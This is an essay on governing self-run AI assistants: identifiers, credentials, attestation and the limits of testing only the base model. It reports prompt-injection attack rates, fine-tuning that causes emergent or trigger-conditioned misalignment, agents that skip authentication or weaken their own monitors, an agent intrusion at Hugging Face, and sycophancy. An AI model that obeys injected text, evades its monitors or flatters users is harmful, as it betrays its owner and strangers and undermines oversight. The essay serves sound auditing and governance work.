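Suppose researchers proved that self-run assistants delete twice as many inboxes as hosted ones. An owner could accept the finding and still keep hers, much as people ride motorcycles knowing that cars are safer. She needs to know the added risk for her choice to mean much, but the evidence could not settle how much her independence is worth. Whether owners understand and supervise their assistants well enough to be in control at all is a separate, factual question.

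### Harm to people who never agreed

The motorcyclist's reasoning fails when someone else is likely to get hurt. An owner can accept the risk of losing her own inbox, but the inbox also contains other people's messages. Privacy International raises this concern about company assistants, which may send data about a user's friends to remote servers. An assistant that she runs on a local model avoids that transfer, but a prompt injection could still make it forward the same messages to a criminal. The owner may also be a criminal, and a model altered to stop refusing requests can help write fraudulent messages to thousands of strangers who had no say in its settings.

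Loyalty makes this worse when the owner means harm, because a perfectly loyal assistant would serve a fraudster as well as it serves anyone else. Gwern writes that "the principal's ethics are not the GA-developer's problem", where the principal is the owner and GA stands for guardian angel. That rule may be tolerable for a system that drafts essays in its owner's voice, but it is much harder to defend for one that can send mail and spend money. Kapoor and colleagues are more cautious, admitting that an economy of agent advocates would be riskier than one that platforms control, and that advocates might embolden malicious users.

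One reply to the worry that user-controlled assistants could harm outsiders is that hosted assistants do too, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed. The fair comparison is therefore with real providers, including their mistakes. Another reply is that potential victims could have assistants of their own. Gwern imagines "guardian angels" screening everyone's messages as one layer of society's defences. At $1,000 a month, though, the first buyers would be chief executives and researchers, and his great-aunt would not have this protection against fraudsters until the price fell.

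A third reply is to punish the people who do harm and leave everybody else's tools alone. This requires finding them, which is difficult if an operator runs an open-weight model through a false account. Kapoor and colleagues, who support user control, therefore propose some limits on it. They want agents to carry credentials that connect their actions to a responsible person or company, probably without publishing the name. They would also route transactions between agents through clearinghouses that monitor for fraud and offer some recourse.

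Bounded personalisation starts from such limits. *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), by Hannah Rose Kirk and co-authors, proposes three tiers of rules for language models. The law sets restrictions that nobody can switch off. The organisation providing the model may add its own restrictions or requirements. Users then adapt the model to themselves within those rules. The mail assistant's owner could decide how blunt its letters are and whether it may accept appointments without asking, but she could not set it to impersonate her bank.

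Limits on what users can configure are easy to agree on for fraud but harder for other uses. An owner may find it useful for her assistant to keep a file on everyone who writes to her, or to contact a late-paying customer every hour, but the people affected may find it unpleasant. Someone has to decide such cases, and if a provider decides them all, users have more settings but are still under the single overseer they wanted to escape.

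A provider can enforce the first two tiers on a hosted assistant, but no company can do so when the model's weights are open. Any limits that still work must then come from outside the assistant, either from the courts or from the mail services, banks and other systems it acts through.

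## The case for shared controls outside any one provider

Supporters of shared controls would let people configure their assistants more or less as they like, and would put checks at the points an assistant has to pass through to affect anyone else: the websites and services it calls, payment and identity systems, and the large data centres where some assistants run. A bank, for example, can refuse a payment without knowing anything about the software that requested it. Each company could check the activity that reached it, though none would see everything an assistant does.

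Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out the first full version of this idea in *Visibility into AI Agents*, though they presented their measures as options for further study, not for immediate adoption. They define visibility as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how. Testing a model before release can't provide this information, because users change the model afterward.

### Identifiers, cards, monitoring and logs

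An agent identifier might be a watermark on an image or an extra line in the header of a request to a website. Designers have to decide which actions carry the identifier, who can read it and how much it reveals. The least revealing kind shows only that an AI is acting. A unique identifier picks out one installation, so a bank could tell one owner's OpenClaw agent from another's.

An agent card is a record linked to the identifier. It can describe the base model (including test results and past incidents), the individual assistant's tools, permissions and goals, and the people and companies behind it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues imagine a regulator receiving reports of an agent that runs financial scams. The regulator uses the identifier to find the card, then asks the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down. A self-run assistant has no such company, so its card would have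 to identify the owner. The card would also go out of date whenever she installed a skill, unless the harness updated it.

Real-time monitoring software checks actions as they happen and can hold one back until the user confirms it. Because each check must be immediate, it works best for clear rules such as a spending cap or a forbidden tool. No one has to store the text it checks, which matters to customers with confidential material. It can also compare agents with each other, which is useful because rapid transfers that may be harmless from one agent could overwhelm a market if thousands make them together.

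Activity logs help people work out afterwards what happened. The company running an agent can record how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, and the company behind the tool can record what the agent did with it. Some harms, such as bias in a hiring agent, take a long time to appear, so logs may have to be kept after the agent is retired. Keeping detailed records for that long makes the loss of privacy worse.

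Most of the 2024 paper is about agents that a company runs for its users. The last part covers agents that people run themselves, which other companies would have to check.

### Where the checks would be

The compute provider, the company that owns the hardware, is one candidate for applying shared controls. Someone running a vast number of agents will usually rent the many machines they need, because renting at that scale tends to be cheaper. The compute provider would notice the size of the order and could ask for proof that the operator uses identifiers or keeps logs.

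This would not affect a mail assistant running on one laptop. It could reach some people who run the biggest open models, because those models need more than a home computer. But a compute provider can know that a customer has rented a large machine without knowing what the machine is doing, and the encrypted machines that Gwern wants for his guardian angels would keep the provider from finding out.

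Banks, shops, mail services and other companies whose systems agents use are better placed to apply shared controls. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that these companies could require an identifier for access, whatever model or harness the assistant uses. An agent could avoid this requirement by using the ordinary website and pretending to be a person. Companies could try to detect that, or demand proof of human identity for risky actions, though a capable agent might forge the documents. The researchers still expected many users to accept identifiers, because interfaces designed for software are easier for agents to use.

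A successor paper by Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compares the approach to road safety. Driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights and speed cameras affect everyone on the road. The paper also proposes agent channels, separate entrances for AI traffic. If malicious text began spreading from one agent to the next, a bank could close its agent channel while people kept logging in as usual. Services could attract agents to the channel by letting them make more requests there. Chan and colleagues warned that this might work only for a while, since agents would soon be able to handle websites made for people. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the incentive is probably already weaker.

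Shared controls mainly apply to what assistants do through services that can refuse them access, so they don't cover some harms. Without calling an outside service, an assistant can wipe the files on its owner's disk or explain to her how to attack a website. An agent that breaks into a system, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, doesn't request access or present an identifier.

### A bank transfer

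Suppose an invoice for $180 arrives from the plumber, and the owner tells her self-run assistant to pay it. The proposals could fit together like this, with invented figures for the limits:

1. Before any payment, the owner proves who she is to an issuer, which might be the bank itself. The issuer gives her assistant a credential, a signed digital statement that the assistant acts for a verified person and may pay out up to $200 at a time. The credential lasts a day and the harness renews it automatically.
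2. The harness sends the bank the amount, the account number on the invoice and the assistant's identifier. It signs the request with a secret key that only this installation holds.
3. The bank checks the signature, checks that it trusts the issuer, and makes sure that the credential has neither expired nor appeared on a list of cancelled ones.
4. The bank sets its own limit. The owner has never paid this account before, so the bank allows only $100 without confirmation and asks her about the rest through its own app. She approves the full payment.
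5. The harness writes the transfer to its log and the bank writes it to a separate one.
6. A week later the plumber asks for his money. The invoice was a forgery with someone else's account number on it. The owner complains, and the bank revokes the credential by adding it to the list of cancelled ones. The assistant's next request fails at the third step.

Ordinary software at the bank enforces the bank's limit, so the limit applies whatever the forged invoice led the model to do. That software also needs to be outside the model's control. In a test by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, described in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), agents had to authenticate each other but occasionally agreed to skip authentication.

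The bank's log is useful because neither the assistant nor its owner can edit it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company points out that agents have weakened their own monitors. He advises treating an agent's record of its actions as a claim and checking it against the receiving system's log. The bank can also notice when the same fraudulent account collects money from many self-run assistants whose owners don't know each other. This restores a little of the broad view a provider has of the assistants it hosts.

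Revoking the credential does not recover the $180, and the identifier leads to the owner, who is the victim. Revocation also affects only the bank, so the assistant would still have access to the owner's mail until she revoked that too. Chan, Wei and colleagues note that the tokens agents use today are specific to one service, so they can't be used to link what an agent does at the bank with what it does elsewhere.

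Revocation becomes harder if the assistant has passed some of its authority to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent research, describes a system called VERA that keeps a map of who has authorised whom. VERA can withdraw one authorisation without stopping a shared agent, as long as another valid authorisation still leads to that agent.

### What attestation proves

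In the example, the bank knows whose assistant it is dealing with but not which software the assistant runs. Cryptographic attestation could provide that information. A protected chip computes a fingerprint of a program as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key that the owner cannot extract. The bank checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one published for, say, the October version of OpenClaw. Changing a single character of the program would change the fingerprint, so a match with a valid signature is good evidence that exactly that version started on genuine hardware.

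The bank can know which software ran without knowing whether it will behave safely. Two assistants with the same attested harness can have different memories and read different mail, and a forged invoice in one assistant's mail would not change its software fingerprint. If the attestation also covered the model's weights and the owner's instruction files, the bank would know exactly which system it was dealing with but still could not predict how that system would respond to the next message. Chan, Wei and colleagues note that meaningful guarantees about a system's behaviour are still a research problem, and warn that certifying more than anyone can verify would create a false sense of security.

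Attestation is also hard to combine with user configuration. If an owner edits her harness's code, its fingerprint will no longer match any published one, so a bank that accepted only published fingerprints would exclude the people shared controls are supposed to accommodate. It would be better to attest only a small program that holds the bank credential and enforces the spending cap, and let the owner change everything else. MiniScope, a research system also described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, makes a similar division by keeping reusable credentials with an intermediary so that the agent never sees them.

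### What exists in late 2026

Much of what the bank transfer needs is already in use, though companies built it for other purposes. OAuth is the common standard for letting one program act for a person in another service, as when the mail agent's owner connects the agent to Gmail. *AI Identity* (2026), an April review of the relevant standards, found that OAuth handles a direct grant from a person to an agent well but cannot track authority passed along a chain of agents. The review rated SPIFFE and the related WIMSE the most mature option for proving which software is connecting. They give programs short-lived credentials tied to attestation, but they were designed for companies' servers and do little for someone running an agent on a laptop.

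The agent protocols provide only some of the control needed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects assistants to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Both have standard ways to authenticate the two ends of a connection and grant broad permissions, but neither ties authority to a specific action, such as one payment to one plumber. *AI Identity* adds that MCP leaves out agent identity by design, and that A2A's signatures show only that nobody has altered the data.

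America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on agent identity. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which drew more than 600 responses. In October, Booth (2026) and three co-authors published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Under these principles, as summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access and a log that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. Its demonstrations and practical guide are still to come, and it is still inviting comments through the project's page, NCCoE's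 *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

NIST has finished one relevant set of guidelines, which covers how long tokens should last, how to revoke them and what to log, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). The guidelines are for federal agencies and cloud companies and apply to tokens in general, whether a person or an agent uses them.

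| Control | Status in late 2026 | Main gap for a self-run assistant |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | In wide use | Can't follow authority from one agent to the next |
| SPIFFE | In use for company software | Not designed for home computers |
| MCP and A2A | Published standards | Permissions are too broad for single actions |
| NIST's token guidelines | Final | General guidance with no scheme for agents |
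| NIST's agent identity principles | Published; guide still to come | No finished design to install |
| Identifier that works across services and leads to an accountable person | Proposals and research | No common issuer or format |

The standards are weakest for people who run their own assistants. In an August post, *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) argued that agents should have their own identities. According to a summary by the Japanese technology site @IT, when an owner lets an assistant use her login, a service can't easily tell which of them acted. Agents that run on a local machine under the owner's account are also hard to list in a central register. Work on telling consumers apart from their agents is at an early stage.

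Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, is more pessimistic about the software around OpenClaw. He listed 64 functions that a working society of agents would need and found that the software covered at most 19% of them. Nearly all of the covered functions were technical. The exact figure depends on a framework borrowed from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, but his finding that the protocols were developed well before anyone was in place to govern their use is consistent with the state of the standards.

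### Operators who will not identify themselves

A fraudster has no reason to register his assistant. He can run an open-weight model with no identifier, or have it imitate a person. Supporters of shared controls reply that he still needs other people's services to get any money. If a bank refuses large transfers from unidentified agents and checks the identity of people who claim to be acting for themselves, he has to get past the bank's checks as well as his own model's safeguards. The reply is much weaker for email, because strangers must be able to email each other, and a scam message can persuade the victim to make the payment herself.

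An attacker may also find it easier to use a stolen identifier than to go without one. Pirch and colleagues call OpenClaw-style agents a prime target because they hold their owners' account credentials. Ruan reports that a breach at Moltbook, a social network for agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens. Stealing an issuer's signing key is worse, since the thief can then make new tokens at will. Help Net Security reports that foreign attackers forged tokens with a stolen commercial signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one American government agency. Short-lived tokens and tokens that work only with a second key reduce the damage from theft. They don't help when a prompt injection hijacks the assistant, because the assistant then makes the attacker's request with its own valid credential.

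Even a check at the bank may push some payments elsewhere. Ruan mentions an OpenClaw skill that lets agents make blockchain transactions on their own.

Identifiers are more useful for accidents. The owner whose assistant deleted her inbox or paid a forged invoice wasn't trying to hide, and she would probably like her bank to distinguish her assistant's payments from her own.

### Anonymity and graded access

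Linking every action to a legal name would do serious harm. Chan, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. The harm would be greater with assistants than with most software, because a record of an assistant's actions is nearly a record of its owner's life.

They reply that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only for good reason, much as an internet provider can identify a subscriber in a criminal investigation. The plumber's booking system might receive only confirmation that a real person is behind the request. This keeps the owner's name from the plumber, but she still has to trust the intermediary, which hackers can break into and governments can pressure.

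Giving an agent a different identifier on each service would make its user harder to track. But it would also be harder to notice when one agent had harmed people on several services, and detecting this is one of the main reasons to have identifiers. Any design has to give up some of the user's privacy or some ability to detect such harm.

Most supporters would therefore require more identification when more is at stake. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest starting with services such as laboratories that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, and with businesses before private individuals. An assistant could then read public web pages with no identifier, book a plumber with a label showing only that an AI is acting, and transfer a large sum only if a person is accountable for it. Investigators' access could also range from overall statistics to named records, for which they would have to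 show a compelling need.

Thresholds leave room for fraud in small amounts. Small payments don't require identifiers, so someone with a thousand assistants could keep each payment below the limit and nobody could connect the payments. American futures regulators have faced a similar problem, and they collect the identities of traders above a certain size so that they can add up positions held through different accounts and brokers. A bank could do something similar with its own customers, but if the payments were spread across many banks, the banks would have to share data.

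### Who controls access

Critics of central providers may feel that shared controls only replace one gatekeeper with several. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn that if important services accepted agents only from certified companies, people would face strong pressure to use those companies, whatever their logging practices and even if their agents worked badly in the user's language. A few firms also dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. *AI Identity* raises the prospect of a "two-tiered web", presumably one that serves approved agents well and everyone else badly.

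Certifiers can also fail. TRUSTe sold seals vouching for websites' privacy policies and often did not check the policies. In research that Chan, Wei and colleagues cite, sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A seal for safe agents could easily fail in the same way, since the operators with the most to hide would gain the most from buying one.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues would rather begin with voluntary standards, and they point to Let's Encrypt as a model. This non-profit helped make secure connections common by automatically issuing the certificates that secure websites need, free of charge. A similar body could give any OpenClaw owner an identifier without making them move to a hosted assistant. But Let's Encrypt checks only that someone controls a web address, which a machine can do in seconds. Tying an assistant to an accountable person requires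 checking that person's identity, which costs more and gives the issuer personal data to protect.

Services could also accept unidentified agents and leave courts to consider identification afterwards. An owner whose assistant caused harm would then face less liability if she had used an identifier and kept proper logs. American health privacy law already treats organisations more leniently when they have followed recognised security practices. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, also argues that new technical and legal infrastructure should support liability, partly because he doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement can keep up with so many agents acting so quickly. This approach would give owners more freedom than refusing unidentified agents outright, and it would suit the careful owner of a mail assistant. It would do little to deter someone who expects never to be found,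 so even the more lenient proposals would still have services refuse unidentified agents for large transfers and dangerous materials.

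## Whether testing a model shows how configured assistants will behave

A bank can't predict from a credential how an assistant will respond to the next forged invoice. Audits are supposed to help with that, but most published safety audits test a base model on its own, by sending it questions and scoring the answers. The owner of the mail assistant runs the same model with her own instructions, stored memories, a Gmail skill and permission to send. Some of her assistant's failures can't occur in a test of the base model, because a model without a mail tool can't forward a bank statement. Others depend on whether her additions change how the model responds.

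If such changes are usually small, one laboratory can test a model for all its users, which favours central oversight. If they are often large, somebody has to test the configured assistants themselves, and there are too many to test one by one.

### How many assistants an auditor would have to test

Suppose a harness offers 20 optional skills and each owner can install any combination of them. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and testing them one at a time for a minute each would take about two years. This count excludes differences in the owners' instructions, memories and choice of model, and the real number of available skills is over a million.

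The job may be easier than the figure makes it look. If harmful interactions involve at most two skills, the auditor needs to cover only the 20 single skills and the 190 pairs, and one test assistant with ten skills covers 45 pairs at once. A failure could still require five particular skills and a particular memory, but most failures probably don't.

An auditor could instead test assistants that people are actually using. Suppose 500,000 are running, and the auditor tests 1,000 at random and sees no failures. If a fraction p of all the assistants would fail, the chance that all 1,000 pass is (1 − p)^1000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of clean tests. The true number of failing assistants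 might be zero, but as many as 1,500 of the 500,000 could still fail. Lowering that limit to 50 would take 30,000 clean tests.

Even this requires a test that can trigger the failure. An assistant that leaks documents only when a letter has a certain kind of attachment will pass if none of the test letters has one.

The calculation also requires a random sample, and nobody has a list of self-run assistants to draw one from. A provider can pick accounts at random from its own records. An outside auditor looking for OpenClaw owners could ask for volunteers, who are probably more careful than average, or scan the internet for exposed installations, whose owners are probably less careful. Identifying assistants by their traffic doesn't work well either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that only seven published stable details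 that websites could use to recognise them. Six used browser labels that looked like Chrome's and blended in with human visitors.

Altered models are easier to find because many people publish theirs, but choosing which to test is still difficult. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) started from about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small open models on Hugging Face. A keyword filter cut these to about 1,300, a language model scored their documentation, and the researchers picked a varied set from the top scorers, keeping 14 for the evaluation. Selecting by documentation is a sensible way to find models that researchers can understand, but someone who documents a model well may also have trained it more carefully, so the 14 can't be treated as representative of the rest.

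### Models that someone has retrained

In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned (further trained) several models on a narrow set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The resulting models also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The team named this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models. It did not appear when the team trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

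The frequency of the effect depends heavily on the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team measured its 20% rate on eight questions it had selected afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein then repeated the experiment with 240 new prompts on GPT-4o and 12 open models. One prompt asked the model to finish a sentence about being betrayed by someone it had trusted. A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described going after the person with a gun.

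GPT-4o showed the effect again. Only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment scores in all four models it tested, but these were two OpenAI models and two large Qwen models, with 235 billion and 397 billion parameters. Large models seem to be susceptible to the effect, while small ones mostly are not. An owner who retrains a model on her own computer will probably use a small one, so this effect is more of a concern for a company adapting a large model.

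The wider misbehaviour is also partly avoidable. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies at intervals during training and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task before the misbehaviour appeared. Stopping at that point usually prevents it, provided that somebody tests the saved copies. Training on reckless medical advice, however, made all 12 of the models they tried score worse on the safety prompts, and stopping early enough to avoid this left much of the task unlearned.

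Few people train their assistants on sabotaged code or bad medical advice, so it matters more that retraining on harmless data can also weaken safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several experiments in which as few as 100 examples severely damaged safeguards. In *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), researchers trained a small Llama model to play characters. Its average score on three tests of refusing harmful requests fell from 95.06 to 83.32, a drop that an audit of the original model would have missed.

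Tests of the original model still have some value. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning, and could use it to predict how the fine-tuned version would score. This is still far from an audit procedure. A good score before fine-tuning also offers little reassurance, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that the best-aligned models lost the most alignment when trained on insecure code.

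Auditing the altered model instead of the original can also miss misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, one in five of which was for a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned in the standard test, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers in the form of Python code.

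An owner could put a formatting rule like that in her assistant's instruction file for innocent reasons. An auditor would know to try it only after seeing the training data, which people who publish altered models don't always describe. Dubiński and colleagues call their set-ups small-scale and artificial, and they knew which triggers to look for because they had planted the bad examples. Their results show that a standard audit can miss such failures, but not how many altered models have them.

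### Instructions and memories

Most owners never change the model's weights, but nearly all of them add something to its instructions or memory. Much of the research on the effects of these additions concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The mail assistant, for example, could agree that a suspicious invoice looks fine because its owner seems to think so.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how often 14 models agreed with a user when they should not have. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. After a long conversation about science and technology, the profile's effect fell to 3.87 points. A test run in an empty session may therefore produce different results from one run partway through a long conversation.

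Other studies report more mixed results. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that memory profiles did not make Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, perhaps because that model was poor at building profiles. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine leading models and found that the direction of the effect depended on the assistant's role. Personal information made a model acting as an adviser more willing to challenge the user's assumptions, but it made a model acting as a friend give up its position more easily when the user pushed back. A user can change the assistant's role from adviser to friend with one line in an instruction file.

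Memory can also weaken refusals. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless long-term memories about a user biased how models interpreted that user's requests, so that dangerous ones seemed legitimate. The effect was substantial across models. The tests used single questions to assistants without tools, so they can't show what happens when an assistant can also take actions such as sending email.

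Rules meant to make an assistant safer can also backfire. *SOCpilot* (2026) had two models plan responses to 200 real security incidents, with and without the organisation's policy in the prompt. Adding the policy improved compliance in GPT-5.2 and worsened it in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across both models, the share of plans that broke the policy rose from 45% to 67%. An owner who writes "ask me before you send anything" would be wise to check that her model follows it.

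Test length also matters. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten models built to play companions in conversations of up to seven turns. Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, 83.58% did so only after the first reply. An audit that asked only single questions would have missed these, and months of use with an assistant that has memory are in some ways one long conversation.

In some cases, though, the user's settings appear to matter much less than the underlying system. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) simulated people in crisis talking to three characters on Character.AI. The friend produced a high level of harmful content in 85.0% of trials, the bully in 86.7% and the therapist in 92.5%. Claude Sonnet 5, a general assistant, did so in 10.0%. The results varied much less between characters than between products. However, the study tested only three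 characters, and its figures can't separate the effect of the model from that of the character format.

### Whole agents

Studies that test one layer at a time don't show how the layers behave when combined with each other and with tools. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) introduces TRACE, a free software package for testing this. It runs on Pi, an open harness that OpenClaw has also used as its engine. A researcher using TRACE describes one complete assistant and variants that each change a single part, such as one memory. TRACE runs every variant repeatedly, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and records everything the model received and did.

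Hagar used it to test whether memories about a user change the sources an agent cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections, with no memory and with each of nine short memories. Hagar ran each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials. The search tool always returned the same ten articles for a given question, so differences in the available articles could not explain the results. One of the ten articles contained a false claim or conspiracy theory.

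A memory that the user liked a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted the sources to the right about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. Memories that the user was a Democrat or had a particular occupation had no clear effect, and neither did one about a houseplant, which Hagar included as a placebo.

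Putting a user's favourite newspaper first is arguably good service. The results were harder to defend when the memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was working on a theory about the integrity of the election. Citations of the misleading article rose by 6.3 points on average, but the models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 cited it in 24% of answers without the memory and 54% with it, while the three OpenAI models never cited it. A citation isn't an endorsement, and the test used only five questions. Still, someone who audited only Opus 5.5 without memories would have found less than half the citation rate that occurred with a two-sentence memory.

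The harness can matter even more when someone attacks the assistant. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 128 simulated jobs, each combining an ordinary request from the owner with a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent had to read. Four of the models ran in three harnesses, including OpenClaw. The table shows the share of runs in which the attack succeeded.

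| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack in CAISI's tests. The harness study used different attacks, so its results are only loosely comparable with CAISI's, but the gap between 12.6% and 54.7% comes from the harness study alone, with the same attacks. The model also mattered, since Kimi K2.6 did worst in all three harnesses, though only narrowly in Hermes. A test of the bare model might have steered people away from Kimi, but it would almost certainly not have shown that GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four in Nanobot and much less safe than MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw.

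Bai and colleagues also found that GLM-5.2, running in OpenClaw, identified a specific risk in 92.2% of runs, yet the attack still succeeded in more than half. An auditor who asks a model whether a letter looks malicious may therefore get the right answer from an assistant that then obeys the letter. All three harnesses were most vulnerable when the job was to set up the harness itself, where an attack could change a security setting during work the owner had authorised. Every job contained an attack, so these rates don't estimate how often assistants fail in daily use.

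Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found much smaller effects. He ran 60,112 evaluations of six models, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold (software that organises a model's work, much as part of a harness does). The tests covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, and two of the three changed the average score by less than two points. The third, which splits a question into parts for several copies of the model, lowered the average by 7.3 points. Much of that drop may be an artefact, because splitting the question left most of the copies without the multiple-choice options they needed.

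These findings are consistent if a harness has little effect on how a model answers questions but a large effect on what an attacker can get it to do with tools. Base-model audits would then be fairly good evidence about a chatbot with some saved preferences, but poor evidence about an agent that reads messages from strangers. Even for the chatbot, averages can hide large differences between models. Splitting the questions raised Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy by 16.8 points and lowered Llama 4's by 18.8, and Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

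Better models may not close the gap between how a model tests and how a configured assistant behaves. In tests of coding agents, *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the choice of harness affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. It also found that one model, Qwen3.8-27B, fell for far fewer attacks than its general ability would suggest, and named safety training as the likely reason. Some of what a developer builds into a model evidently persists in a harness.

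### What automated testing can add

Testing many configurations no longer takes much work. In TRACE, a researcher can try another memory by adding a few lines to a text file and running the software. A model can also do the examining. *PROBE* (2026) trains an auditing model to look for policy breaches by agents that use tools, and includes a test on Gemma, a model family absent from the auditor's training. An auditor like this could presumably work through thousands of combinations of skills overnight.

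An automated search would be best at detecting that a failure exists. It would not show how common the failure is among real assistants, because the software generates its own configurations without data on which ones people use. The dangerous combinations it finds may be ones that nobody has installed.

Scoring errors also become serious when real failures are rare. If an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of good answers, 1,000 tests of perfectly safe assistants will produce about ten false alarms. That is a problem for an auditor trying to show that the failure rate is below three in 1,000. People can recheck the flagged cases, but this won't find failures that the judge missed. The choice of scoring method can affect the results more than the behaviour being scored. Gringras found that recognising refusals by simple keyword matching would have created, reversed or overstated four of his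 five exploratory findings.

Automation works better once auditors know which additions they can ignore. The houseplant and the user's occupation made no clear difference in Hagar's experiment, and two of Gringras's scaffolds each lowered the average score by only 0.8 points. This evidence suggests auditors should start with retrained weights and with harnesses that handle strangers' text, then look at memories relevant to the task. Checking individual skills before anyone installs them could replace part of this auditing.

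Self-run assistants are easier to study in this way than hosted ones. TRACE needs an open harness, in which a researcher can read everything the model receives and replace any part of it. Hagar notes that commercial products don't often let users fully see or control their memory systems. An outsider can type questions into a hosted assistant but can't hold its memory and search results fixed while changing one thing. However, TRACE doesn't reproduce any commercial product, so its findings may not apply to those products. An OpenClaw owner could go further and give an auditor a complete copy of her assistant, though she should remove other people's letters first.

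### What developers of hosted agents disclose

Providers can run all these tests on their own products, with better access than any outsider. The public can judge the results only if providers publish them, and most publish very little. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents they studied, most of which are closed commercial products. In 135 of these 240 searches, they found nothing public. They found no public internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and no public information about testing by outsiders for 23.

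Only four of the agents Staufer and colleagues surveyed had a safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also make the model. Staufer and colleagues warn that reports about the model alone may falsely reassure regulators and buyers. Their survey describes the end of 2025, and companies may have done tests they didn't publish. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about their safety.

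Products that let business customers build their own agents are even harder to audit. Staufer and colleagues describe one from the software company HubSpot, whose customers fill in templates and decide which actions need approval. HubSpot can't anticipate everything its customers will build, and the customers can't inspect the model. So neither can audit a whole agent alone, even though HubSpot hosts them all.

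A provider can audit the configured assistants it hosts, but few providers are publicly known to have done so. Supporters of central oversight can reasonably say that a law could change that, whereas no law can give anyone a list of self-run assistants.

### An audit that would settle the question

Researchers wrote most of the configurations in these experiments themselves. A more convincing study would take a random sample of live assistants and copy each one with its instructions, memories, skills and permissions, replacing the real accounts with simulated ones. Researchers would then run the same tests on the copy and on its base model, with the base model in a plain harness that has the same basic tools. They would have to repeat the tests several times because the same assistant's results can vary between runs.

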